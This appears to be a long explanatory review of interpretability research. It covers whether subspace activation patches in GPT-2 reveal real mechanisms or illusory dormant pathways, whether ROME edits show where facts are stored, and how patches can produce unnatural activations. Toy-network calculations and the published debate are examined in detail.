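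There is also a structural reason to search the residual stream rather than an MLP layer. At any token, the residual stream after layer 8 contains everything layers 0 to 8 have contributed there, whereas a signal can skip an MLP layer because the stream runs past it. When the MLP layer was patched, the real signal travelled along the stream while the patch opened a second route through the layer. After layer 8, there is no second route at the last token for an earlier component to use. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual stream is a safer place to search, and recommend checking any direction by more than its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* cites this advice to defend its own patches, which it applied to the residual stream.

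This direction is safer, but it is still open to doubt. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that it has a larger effect than a full patch of the stream, 140.7% against 123.6%, which needs its own explanation. The case for the direction also depends heavily on earlier work on the circuit. Without that work, nobody would have known which heads to take the gradient from, or which heads should be writing the signal. Researchers don't have this knowledge of the circuit for most behaviors of most models.

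### Why such directions should be common

Makelov and colleagues expect to find directions like the one in layer 8 wherever two components communicate past an MLP layer. Suppose an early component writes a two-valued concept to the residual stream along a direction r, a later component reads it from there, and an MLP layer between them plays no role. The researchers argue that the neurons of that layer will contain both ingredients of the artefact.

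The first ingredient is a direction u that can affect the output. A direction does this if moving the layer's activation along it makes the layer write along r, which means that Wu = r for the down-projection W. Such a u is guaranteed to exist for every r if W has *full rank*, meaning that its outputs can reach every direction in the residual stream. One choice is u = W⁺r, where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, a standard substitute for the inverse of a non-square matrix. Whether real layers have full rank is an empirical question. In GPT-2 Small they do, since the singular values of the MLP matrices, which measure how much each matrix stretches different directions, are almost all well above zero in all 12 layers.

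The direction u must also be dormant, but the argument for this is less rigorous. If the layer takes no part in the task, its activations along u should not vary much with the concept. This is plausible, but Makelov and colleagues assume it without deriving it.

The second ingredient is a direction in the null space along which activations vary with the concept. The layer first multiplies the stream by another full-rank matrix, so the two values of the concept remain separable, meaning that a flat boundary can divide their activations. The layer then applies a non-linear function, which in GPT-2 leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes most negative ones close to zero. This step could mix the two groups, and so could discarding the row-space part, which is necessary because the direction has to lie in the null space.

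To see how much damage these steps do, Makelov and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 web texts and compared the arrangement of activations before and after them. Write x for a token's activation before the non-linearity, and z for the null-space part of its activation afterwards. For many sets of four tokens i, j, k and l, they tested whether

(z_i − z_j)·(z_k − z_l) ≈ λ (x_i − x_j)·(x_k − x_l)

with the same positive number λ throughout a layer. If this held exactly, the differences between activations would keep their relative lengths and angles, and only the overall scale would change. A straight-line fit explained about 80% or more of the variation in every layer except the first.

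They also proved a lemma that if the relation holds exactly, any two groups that are separable before the non-linearity are still separable after it. This is because we can write the direction that separates the groups as a weighted sum of differences between activations. If we take the same weighted sum of the transformed differences, every relevant dot product is multiplied by λ, so the groups stay separable. But the measured relation is only approximate, and the lemma doesn't give a bound on how much error is tolerable. We therefore have good evidence to expect this step to hold in real models, but no proof.

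Two further experiments tested separability more directly. The first used linear regression to predict the residual stream's component along random directions from the MLP neurons, and the regressions explained 71% of the variance on average. The second added or subtracted a small multiple of a random direction and trained a classifier to tell which. The classifier was right 99.6% of the time when the shift was a tenth of the length of the stream's activation, 87% at a hundredth, and 69% at a ten-thousandth. However, both experiments used the neurons' full activations. The argument depends on the null-space part alone carrying the information, which only the comparison on web texts tested.

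If both ingredients exist, their sum gives an artefact, though the argument doesn't predict how strong it will be. In the conference version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues call their case for prevalence informal and write, "We do not prove this". They also note that researchers have often found components that communicate across several layers, with most of the MLP layers in between playing no significant role. If each of those layers contains a direction that appears to carry the signal, it would be surprising for the model to use them all.

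The layer-by-layer results from Wu and colleagues fit this picture, though the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. When they searched the MLP neurons of all 12 layers for name position, accuracy was 2% in layer 7, 4% in layer 8, 2% in layer 9 and zero in every other layer. The MLP layers that follow at least one S-inhibition head and precede at least some of the name movers are layers 7 to 10, so the only mismatch is layer 10, where DAS found nothing. They also agree that directions of this kind will be common in MLP layers, although they reject the word "illusion" for them.

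This evidence comes from one small model and one narrow task. More recent work has planted similar pathways in larger models, and Makelov and colleagues also looked for the effect in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts.

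## Does changing a fact through a layer show that the fact is stored there?

Changing a fact by editing one layer does not show that the layer stored the fact. Researchers can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing the weights of a single MLP layer, even one that seems to play little part in recalling where the tower is. Makelov and colleagues found that such an edit is closely related to a subspace patch. Both can work by creating a link between subject and answer that the model did not use before.

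### How rank-one editing rewrites a fact

The best-known editing method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed to test a theory about where models keep facts. The theory came from *causal tracing*, a variant of activation patching:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and store its activations. The model answers "Seattle".
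2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the stored activation at one site, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. At that token, MLP layers contributed much more to the recovery than attention did. They proposed that the down-projection W of a middle MLP layer works like a lookup table, where the neurons' activation is the key that identifies the subject and the layer's output is the value that holds facts about the subject.

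If so, it should be possible to write a new entry into the table. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME needs two vectors:

- The *key vector* k is the activation of the layer's neurons at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", averaged over 50 short random texts placed in front of the name.
- The *value vector* y is an output that would make the model answer "Rome" if the layer produced it at that token. Gradient descent finds y, with a penalty for changing the model's general idea of what the Eiffel Tower is.

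ROME then replaces W with

W′ = W + a bᵀ, where a = y − Wk and b = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C describes how the layer's neurons vary together on ordinary text. Since b·k = 1, the edited layer outputs Wk + a = y for the Eiffel Tower. For any other activation x, the edit changes the output by (b·x)a. Makelov and colleagues prove that this b minimizes the variance of that change if activations are normally distributed with covariance C. The edit is called rank-one because every column of a bᵀ is a multiple of the same vector a.

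The small matrix from the first section, with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), maps k = (3, 1, 2) to (4, 2). To make it output (4, 7) instead, we use a = (0, 5) and, if C is the identity matrix, b = (3, 1, 2)/14. The new matrix maps k to (4, 7), but it gives the same output as before for any activation at right angles to k, such as (1, −1, −1).

GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after an edit with ROME, on a standard test of 10,000 facts. Meng and colleagues took their results to confirm "an important role for mid-layer feed-forward modules in storing factual associations".

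### Edits also work where tracing finds little

If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layer where the model stores that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. For each fact, they compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, which they measured with the *rewrite score*:

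rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new, false answer. An edit that raises p from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5, and one that raises it to 1 scores 1.

Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. Yet ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and was above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

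Scores this close to the maximum leave little variation for tracing to predict, which could hide a real relationship. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits by whether they carried over to paraphrases and left facts about similar subjects unchanged. They also tried four other editing tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and several editing methods. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

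Their tentative explanation was that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. On that view, a successful edit shows that a layer can store the fact, but the fact may have been stored elsewhere before the edit.

### Patching facts in GPT-2 XL

Makelov and colleagues studied the same puzzle using subspace patches. They took the first 1,000 entries of CounterFact, a collection of facts that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, and kept the ones GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. From these they drew 40 pairs, five for each of eight relations. The two facts in a pair share a relation but have different answers, like the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum.

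For each pair, DAS learned one direction in an MLP layer's neurons. The patch copied the component along that direction from the last token of one subject to the last token of the other, and DAS chose the direction that most favored the source's answer over the original one. They repeated this in different layers and compared three patches:

- Patching along the learned direction very often changed the answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome".
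- Patching along the row-space part of the same direction did not.
- Patching the entire MLP activation had a negligible effect.

This is the same pattern as in the name-position task, but stronger. The null-space part of each direction also aligned closely with the difference between the two subjects' activations, so it supplied the variation the patch needed.

These layers could still hold part of the fact even though the full patch fails to change the answer. One layer usually contributes only a little to the residual stream, which is why causal tracing often restores several neighboring MLP layers at once, and a single layer's share of the fact could be too small to change the answer by itself. But the full patch transfers all of the layer's normal output for the other subject and the answer stays the same, so transferring that output can't explain the learned direction's effect.

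### Every patch has a matching edit

We can turn any one-dimensional patch in an MLP layer into a weight edit that does the same thing at the patched token. Patching along v from the source activation act_A into the base activation act_B changes the layer's output by

(v·act_A − v·act_B) W v

An edit W + a bᵀ changes the output for the base activation by (b·act_B)a. The two are equal if we choose

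a = (v·act_A − v·act_B) W v, and any b for which b·act_B = 1

Makelov and colleagues point out that choosing b = C⁻¹act_B / (act_Bᵀ C⁻¹ act_B) makes this a ROME edit, with the base activation as the key and the layer's patched output as the value.

In the three-unit network, suppose the first two units again form a layer, with output weights (0, 2). Patching along (1, 1)/√2 from input 5 into input 1 then raises the layer's output by 4. The matching edit has a = 4, and since the layer's base activation is (1, 0), we can take b = (1, 0). The edit changes the output weights to (4, 2), so the first unit, which previously had no effect on the output, now affects it. For input 1, the network outputs 4·1 + 2·0 + 1 = 5 without any patch.

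Unlike a patch, an edit applies to every token and every input. Given input 2, the edited network outputs 10. A real MLP layer has thousands of neurons, so b can be chosen much more freely to respond to one subject and barely to others. When Makelov and colleagues converted their fact patches into edits, the edits had almost the same effects on GPT-2 XL's predictions as the patches.

Going from an edit to a patch is harder. A patch along v can only push as far as the two activations differ along a direction of length 1, and this push turned out to be too small to reproduce ROME's edits. Makelov and colleagues therefore used a looser intervention, in which v can have any length and zero takes the place of the source's component. It turns an activation x into x − (v·x)v, which changes the layer's output by −(v·x)Wv. To imitate an edit, v must have the form

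v = α W⁺a + u, with Wu = 0

where α is a positive number. The first term makes the layer write along a, as the edit does. The null-space term u has no effect on what the layer writes, but it does affect v·x, which determines how much it writes. Choosing u well makes v·x close to −(b·x)/α, so that the intervention responds to the same subjects as the edit. This is the division of labor from the original artefact, with one part supplying the variation and the other supplying the effect.

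In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the two interventions were very similar in their rewrite scores and in how much they disturbed the layer's output overall. The vectors v and b also pointed in nearly the same or opposite directions, as the formula requires. When Makelov and colleagues removed u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. The match is approximate and covers only some layers, which do not include layer 15, where causal tracing had its strongest effect.

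### A legitimate edit, but poor evidence of storage

Patching experiments are meant to show how a model already works, so opening a dormant pathway is a problem. But an edit is meant to change the model, so a new connection that makes it answer "Rome" from now on, without side effects, is a good solution. Makelov and colleagues accept this, and use the word "illusion" only for the inference that a layer must have stored a fact because ROME could change it there.

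ROME's formulas show why a successful edit doesn't imply that the layer stored the fact. The method needs an activation k that identifies the subject and an output y that later layers will turn into the new answer. It then adds a = y − Wk, the difference between y and the layer's current output. If Wk contains the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the edit replaces it. If Wk has nothing to do with Paris, the edit still produces y, which can outweigh what other layers contribute. The rewrite score would be high in both cases.

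This is a plausible explanation of what Hase and colleagues found, and it fits their suggestion that an edit in one layer can override information from others. But Makelov and colleagues compared the interventions only by rewrite score and by how much they disturbed the layer overall. They did not test whether related facts changed too, such as which country the Eiffel Tower is in. Earlier studies they cite found that edits often don't change such facts, which would be surprising if an edit simply corrected the model's only record of where the tower is.

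### Is one pair of facts enough?

Wu and colleagues objected to the design of the fact-patching experiment. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn each direction from a single pair of facts, then tested it on the same pair. DAS can easily overfit a single example, so the direction would probably fail on any other pair. Wu and colleagues also argued that the experiment tests an uninteresting hypothesis. With only one pair, "the model looks up the subject's location here" and "return the source's answer" predict the same output, and any patch that produces the source's answer will confirm the second.

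Both criticisms are correct as far as DAS is concerned. The experiment doesn't show whether DAS would find an artefact if a researcher trained it on many landmarks and tested it on new ones. The name-position experiment is much better evidence on that question because it tested the direction on new sentences.

The conclusion about editing mostly holds even if DAS overfits to a single pair. ROME also changes one fact at a time, using an output vector fitted to that fact, so a single pair is a fair comparison. The algebra that converts a patch into an edit holds for every direction, however a researcher found it. The reverse conversion starts from ROME's edits and doesn't use DAS. Overfitting is also compatible with the null-space explanation. It may explain why DAS found a direction for almost any pair, but it doesn't explain how the direction changed the answer, which it stopped doing without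 its null-space part.

Wu and colleagues add that it would be unsurprising if patching along many different directions could make the model give the source's answer. This supports the narrower conclusion, because a result we would expect in almost any layer is weak evidence that the fact is stored in the layer we patched.

### Does localisation help with editing at all?

Editing studies still use causal tracing to choose layers. *Moir (2026)*, for example, edits the six consecutive layers with the largest total tracing effect. Work from 2026 suggests that tracing can find a useful region of a model but is a poor guide to the best layer for a particular fact.

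Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, and compared using the best layer for each fact with using one fixed layer for all facts. On CounterFact, the fixed layer in GPT-2 XL reached 98.7% accuracy, against 100% when the layer was chosen for each fact. The gap was larger on some other datasets, but the best fixed layer depended mainly on the model and much less on the data. Layers chosen by tracing did better than random ones, though a gradient-based method usually did better still. These results agree with Hase and colleagues that an edit's success depends heavily on the layer, but very little on where the individual fact is supposedly stored.

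The location that causal tracing finds may also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *KnowledgeDebugger (2026)*, causal tracing put the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for a prompt beginning "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. An edit should work for all three prompts, so tracing one of them isn't enough to determine which layer to change.

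Some results are more favorable to tracing. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing effects were strongest, and edits worked best, in early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. The two ranges overlapped but did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose their editing layers by testing them.

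The choice of layer sometimes has little effect on whether an edit succeeds. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models (2026)* reports that edits to Gemma3 succeeded 95.2% of the time in layers chosen by tracing, 94.8% in the last three layers, and 96.0% when layers were chosen separately for each input.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) presents a stronger challenge to the inference from editing to storage, studying truthfulness instead of single facts. Probes picked out 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads as encoding whether an answer is true. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and doing the same at random heads worked much less well. On their own, these results look like good evidence that truthfulness is localized in the model.

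They then searched for the best edit at each set of heads by fine-tuning the model with rank-one updates limited to those heads. The random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning without that restriction. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had scored well with a probe. The chosen heads had done better earlier because the edit was weak. This matters for DAS, which also optimises its intervention for the result the researcher wants to see.

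Location may still matter for some kinds of edit. Overriding a fact only requires the model to give a new answer, whereas erasing it requires that nobody can recover the old one. *Mechanistic Unlearning (2024)* hypothesised that robust edits should target the MLP layers that look up a fact, because an edit further downstream could leave the fact extractable in another way.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested how much location matters, using models in which they knew where the information was. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of invented people. They split these people into six groups, randomly chose 5% of the eligible weights for each group, and let the text about that group change only those weights. Existing unlearning methods stopped the models from giving out the details, but mostly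 changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. A simple gradient-based method aimed at the right weights erased the details much more robustly.

Hase and colleagues found that tracing didn't help with erasing facts either, but they judged erasure by the model's output, a measure that proved misleading in *LACUNA*. Knowing where a fact is stored may therefore help in removing it, even though success in changing the answer is poor evidence of where it was stored. It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary models, whose training does not confine each fact to a preselected set of weights.

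## Is "illusion" the right word?

"Illusion" is a fair word for the mistaken conclusion that a layer carries a concept, but it is misleading for the effect of the patch, which is real. Wu and colleagues reject the word altogether. They call these effects discoveries about distributed representations, which are spread across many neurons, and think interpretability methods ought to find them. The dispute is partly about calculations that we can check and partly about what it means for a model to use a direction.

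The two groups overlap. Atticus Geiger, first author of the paper that introduced DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the version of the criticised paper that appeared at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The November 2023 preprint doesn't list Geiger as an author, but in it Makelov and colleagues thank Geiger for helping to write parts of the paper and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". Wu and colleagues thank Makelov, Lange and Nanda for comments on a draft of the reply.

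The conference version uses a stronger verb than the preprint but qualifies the claim more. In the preprint, a patch can "create" a variable instead of locating one that the model uses. In the conference version, Makelov and colleagues write that it can "fabricate" one, but they contrast this with "robustly localizing" a variable that the model uses in a wide range of contexts, and they add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. The conference version's main text also leaves out the preprint's discussion of why the phenomenon counts as an illusion. Both versions have "illusion" in the title, but the fullest defence of the word is in the preprint, which does not list Geiger as an author.

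### The argument from geometry

Wu and colleagues start from the set of activations that a network's inputs can produce. In the three-unit network, every input x gives the hidden activation (x, 0, x), so this set is a line in three-dimensional space. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so changing the activation along any direction in the plane perpendicular to them, the null space, doesn't affect the output. The line doesn't have to be at right angles to this plane, and in this network it isn't. For x = 1, the activation is the sum of a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a null-space part, (1, −0.4, 0.8), which has 90% of the activation's squared length.

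Real activations also vary a lot in directions that the next matrix ignores. In the GPT-2 XL fact patches, Makelov and colleagues found that the difference between two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the learned direction's null-space part and about 0.4 with its row-space part.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a direction the model uses will usually have a null-space part, so the presence of a null-space part doesn't show that anything is wrong. They would treat a well-supported example of the effect as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure".

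The premise is correct, and the mechanism behind the artefact depends on it, because the disconnected direction has to vary with the concept. But Wu and colleagues overstate their case when they write that interchange interventions stay within the set of natural activations "by construction". A full patch of the hidden layer does, because it inserts an activation from a real run, but a subspace patch may not. Patching from input 5 into input 1 gives (3, 2, 1) along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, 0, 5) along the third unit. Both are off the line of natural activations, so being off the line doesn't by itself show which direction is the artefact.

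### Does the null-space test reject the right answer?

Wu and colleagues support their argument with a counterexample. They apply the null-space test to the third unit, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the one that carries x, and find that it fails. For this they treat all three units as a single layer. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the calculation goes as follows:

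1. Split the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2).
2. Patch along the row-space part. The difference between the inputs has a dot product of 0.8 with it, so the patch adds 0.8 times (0, 0.4, 0.2), or (0, 0.32, 0.16).
3. Compute the output from the new activation, (1, 0.32, 1.16). It is 2·0.32 + 1.16 = 1.8.

Patching the third unit itself raises the output from 1 to 5. Without the null-space part, the output rises by only 0.8, a fifth of the original effect. If we judged by this result, we would call the third unit an artefact.

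The formula for a subspace patch requires a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. With a vector of length r, the patch moves the activation only r² of the way to the source's value. Here r² is 0.2, which is the fifth that remained. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch of the subspace *spanned by* the row-space part, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. If we rescale the vector to length 1, the patch adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5, so the third unit keeps its whole effect.

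Wu and colleagues did not report the same calculation for the supposed artefact, (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the second row of this table is a new calculation, as is the last column:

| Direction | Output after patching it | Its row-space part, not rescaled | Its row-space part, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Without rescaling, both directions lose most of their effect, and the third unit loses more. With rescaling, neither loses anything.

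In a footnote, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original code rescales both parts, but they state that this makes the illusory effect even larger. Rescaling actually removes the effect, shrinking the gap between the original patch and the row-space patch from 3.2 to zero. The mistake may come from their formula for this gap, (v_null·Δ) W v_row, where Δ is the difference between the activations. The formula gives 3.2 for the original parts and 8 for the rescaled ones, but it assumes that the two parts add up to v, which is no longer true after rescaling.

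The corrected calculation doesn't support the test either, because both directions now pass. The network has a single output, so the row space has only one dimension, and the row-space part of any direction spans all of it unless that part is zero. Patching that part transfers everything the output depends on, as a full patch would. The test therefore can't distinguish between any two directions with nonzero row-space parts here. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, the row space of an MLP layer has 768 dimensions, and the row-space part of one direction spans only one of them. Vector length also doesn't explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5% in the name-position experiment, because the code rescaled the vector.

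One part of the counterexample still holds. The third unit has 80% of its squared length in the null space, while (1, 1, 0)/√2 has only 60%. A researcher who preferred directions with a smaller null-space part would choose (1, 1, 0)/√2, the wrong one, at least by Makelov and colleagues' account of the network. A large null-space part is therefore weak evidence of an artefact. A better test is whether the effect disappears when we remove that part and patch the rest at full length, in a layer where the test can give either result.

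### Changing the coordinates swaps the roles

There is a more basic problem with the three-unit network, which Makelov and colleagues raised themselves. A footnote in the preprint calls the distinction between disconnected, dormant and faithful directions in this example "artificial", because it depends on the coordinates. Suppose we describe the hidden layer using three other perpendicular directions:

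- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

For input x, the components along these directions are x/√2, −3x/√6 and 0, and the output weights are √2, 0 and √3. The network still computes √2 · x/√2 = x, but now d₁, the supposed artefact, carries x to the output. The component along d₂ varies with x, but the output does not depend on it. The component along d₃ is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

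The third unit is now a mixture of the disconnected direction d₂ and the dormant direction d₃, since (0, 0, 1) is approximately −0.82 d₂ + 0.58 d₃. Patching it from input 5 into input 1 doesn't change the component along d₁, so d₁ still contributes 1 to the output. But the patch moves the component along d₃ from 0 to about 2.31, which contributes the other 4. In these coordinates, patching the third unit works by activating a dormant direction.

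So the third unit looks like the real carrier of x because we drew the network with those three units. Neither the hidden activations nor the outputs make it the real carrier. Makelov and colleagues are less cautious in the conference version, where they write that it "should be obvious" that the third unit carries the information. To call the other direction an artefact, we need a reason to prefer one set of units over another, and a linear toy network doesn't provide one.

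### Two signals that cancel

Wu and colleagues use a different rotation, which replaces the first two units with v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and v′ = (−1, 1, 0)/√2 and leaves the third as it is. The three contributions to the output are then x, −x and x, so the network can be seen as copying its input in two different ways.

This makes the patching results easy to predict. When we patch from input 5 into input 1:

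- patching v gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5;
- patching v′ gives 1 − 5 + 1 = −3;
- patching both gives 5 − 5 + 1 = 1;
- patching the third unit gives 1 − 1 + 5 = 5.

On this reading, the first two units send two opposite signals, rather than containing a dormant pathway that the patch activates. A full patch changes both signals together, while a patch along v changes one without the other.

Makelov and colleagues consider the same reading of GPT-2 Small, in which the layer-8 MLP contains two subspaces that both carry name position but have opposite effects on the output. They admit that patching the whole layer and patching a subspace give conflicting results, and that it isn't clear which should take precedence. They also note that whole components sometimes work against each other, as when Wang and colleagues found heads in the name-position circuit that make the right answer less likely. Still,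 they think it more likely that the layer plays no meaningful part in the task.

One of their reasons is that strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common. This is a good argument against the idea that the model learned two separate signals and then balanced them. It is a weak argument against the description x − x + x, which requires no balancing. Take any disconnected direction and any dormant direction of length 1, and let v and v′ be their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The combined contribution of v and v′ to the layer's output is

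(v·act) W v + (v′·act) W v′ = (v_dorm·act) W v_dorm

The right-hand side barely changes between inputs because v_dorm is dormant. The cancellation follows from how we defined the two directions. Two opposing attention heads differ because each has its own weights and an output we can measure without choosing coordinates, and nothing in the algebra makes those outputs cancel.

The control with random weights is a better argument. We could also describe the untrained layer as holding two position signals that cancel. That description isn't false, but it fits a layer that learned nothing, so it can't tell us what the trained layer learned. The effect is also less of a discovery about representations, since it can occur in a layer that hasn't learned any.

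Makelov and colleagues argue that such subspaces are so prevalent that the model is unlikely to use every MLP layer with one. This implies only that some of the subspaces are artefacts. As they acknowledge, the argument can't rule out any particular layer, so the case against layer 8 has to rest on the measurements made there.

### Are heads and MLP layers the right units?

The roles of directions depend on the coordinates, so much of the defence depends on which coordinates are allowed. Makelov and colleagues concede that if we may mix activations from different components, calling the MLP direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous". In the three-unit network, swapping the roles requires d₂ and d₃, which combine all three units. The equivalent in GPT-2 would be to combine an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream that runs past it.

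They argue against combining attention heads and MLP layers in one unit because the two do different kinds of work. Tasks that involve manipulating text from the prompt, such as identifying the indirect object, often rely mainly on attention heads. Researchers have mostly linked MLP layers to recalling facts and common word pairs. Units that mix the two would probably give more complicated explanations.

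This evidence supports a general preference, but it doesn't show that every concept fits inside one component. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that name position doesn't, since DAS could find it in the layer-8 heads together but not in any one of them. The direction Makelov and colleagues prefer is in the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many components. If researchers can group heads into a larger unit when that is useful, a rule against crossing component boundaries needs more support than evidence that components usually do different jobs.

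A narrower claim is enough for layer 8, though. The neurons of an MLP layer can affect the rest of the model only through the down-projection matrix. If we rotate the neurons' coordinates and rotate the matrix to match, the layer's output stays the same, and so does the set of activations that the matrix maps to zero. We can therefore measure how much the output varies with name position, along the direction that the name movers read, without depending on how we describe the inside of the layer. Makelov and colleagues found that it hardly varies on normal inputs but varies strongly after the patch.

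The measurement rules out swapping the roles, because a swap would require mixing the layer with the stream. It doesn't rule out the reading with two cancelling signals, because that rotation stays inside the layer. The readings with and without cancelling signals predict the same output for every input and every patch, so no patching experiment could distinguish them. They differ only on whether two internal terms that always add up to almost nothing should count as signals.

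### What "the model uses it" means

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether flipping 4% of predictions is a meaningful result and whether a direction fitted to a single pair of facts can show anything. Better experiments could settle both questions and still leave open whether "illusion" is the right word.

Whether "illusion" is the right word depends on what counts as using a direction. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts the results of interventions. If interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, they consider the hypothesized algorithm a faithful explanation of the network's behavior "under the set of interventions we perform". By this standard, the third unit and (1, 1, 0)/√2 are both faithful representations of x, and Wu and colleagues accept this. They write that causal abstraction can't determine whether a network and an algorithm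 have the same structure, and that several correct matches are likely when the network is complex and the algorithm is simple.

They suggest narrowing the choice by testing more of the hidden layer. In the three-unit network, patching the second unit has no effect, while patching v′ gives −3. A hypothesis that assigned a role to every part of the layer would also have to predict such results, so it would be harder to satisfy than one only about where x is. But they expect a sufficiently complex model would still allow several fully correct explanations.

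Makelov and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which a patch should succeed if and only if the subspace represents the concept in a way that is faithful to the model's computation. This standard concerns what the model does when nobody intervenes. It is harder to make precise, and they admit they have no definition of a "ground truth" explanation to compare against. Their case depends on combining several kinds of evidence, including the full patch, the null-space test, the random layer and earlier work on the circuit.

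Wu and colleagues' standard is coherent, but it supports a weaker claim than most readers will infer from a successful patch. If a researcher reports that the layer-8 MLP represents name position, readers will assume that this helps GPT-2 Small choose the right name. The full patch doesn't support that assumption, because replacing all of the layer's activations made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. If the researcher reports only that moving the activations along a certain direction shifts the answer, the report is accurate and there is no illusion.

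Some later authors also apply the word to the conclusion. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* calls the danger an "illusory conclusion". Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a full patch leaves the dormant part unchanged, so the effect is one "that the network does not produce". They also cite the reply by Wu and colleagues for the view that such effects can still be meaningful. These two positions are compatible, because a direction that works only under intervention can be useful for steering a model even if the model never used it to reach its original answer.

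## When does a patch push the model into states it never reaches by itself?

A patch pushes a model into a new state whenever it combines values that the model never produces together. In November 2025, Grant and colleagues showed that several common interventions do this, including simple ones that involve no search. These new states, called divergent representations, are often harmless. But sometimes they activate a part of the network that is inactive on normal inputs, and the model then gives the expected answer through a mechanism it would not use on its own.

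Divergence doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, a choice that greatly complicated the dispute over "illusion". But divergence alone doesn't identify an artefact, because even patching the third unit in the three-unit network creates an unnatural activation. We also need to know what the rest of the network does with the new activation.

### Why two natural activations can combine into an unnatural one

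Suppose the activations at some site have two coordinates and always lie on a circle of radius 1. Let the base activation be (0, 1) and the source activation (1, 0). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre, so it lies off the circle. Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the two values never occur together.

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates always gives a natural activation only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. If the set of natural activations is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. A subspace patch swaps coordinates along the axes DAS has learned, so the box would have to line up with those.

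Real activations are unlikely to have this shape, because concepts tend to occur together. Text that mentions Paris is usually about France, for example, so a patch that changes the city but not the country may create a combination that the model rarely or never computes. Subspace patches are meant to separate concepts, and we need them most when two concepts are closely linked in normal text, which is also when the result is likely to be least natural.

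A full patch avoids the problem at the patched site, but the rest of the network is still processing the base input, so the overall state may be new. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied the part of a patch's effect that depends on what the rest of the model is doing. They proved that this part is bounded above by the product of three quantities: how far the patch moves the component's output, how far the change of input moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the later computation is. For six attention heads in GPT-2 Small's indirect-object circuit, this part grew roughly in proportion to how far the patch moved the activation.

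### How far common interventions stray

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three methods:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the average difference between two groups of activations. They applied it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, following an earlier study of how models keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity.
- A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They replaced activations from the same Llama model with the autoencoder's reconstructions.
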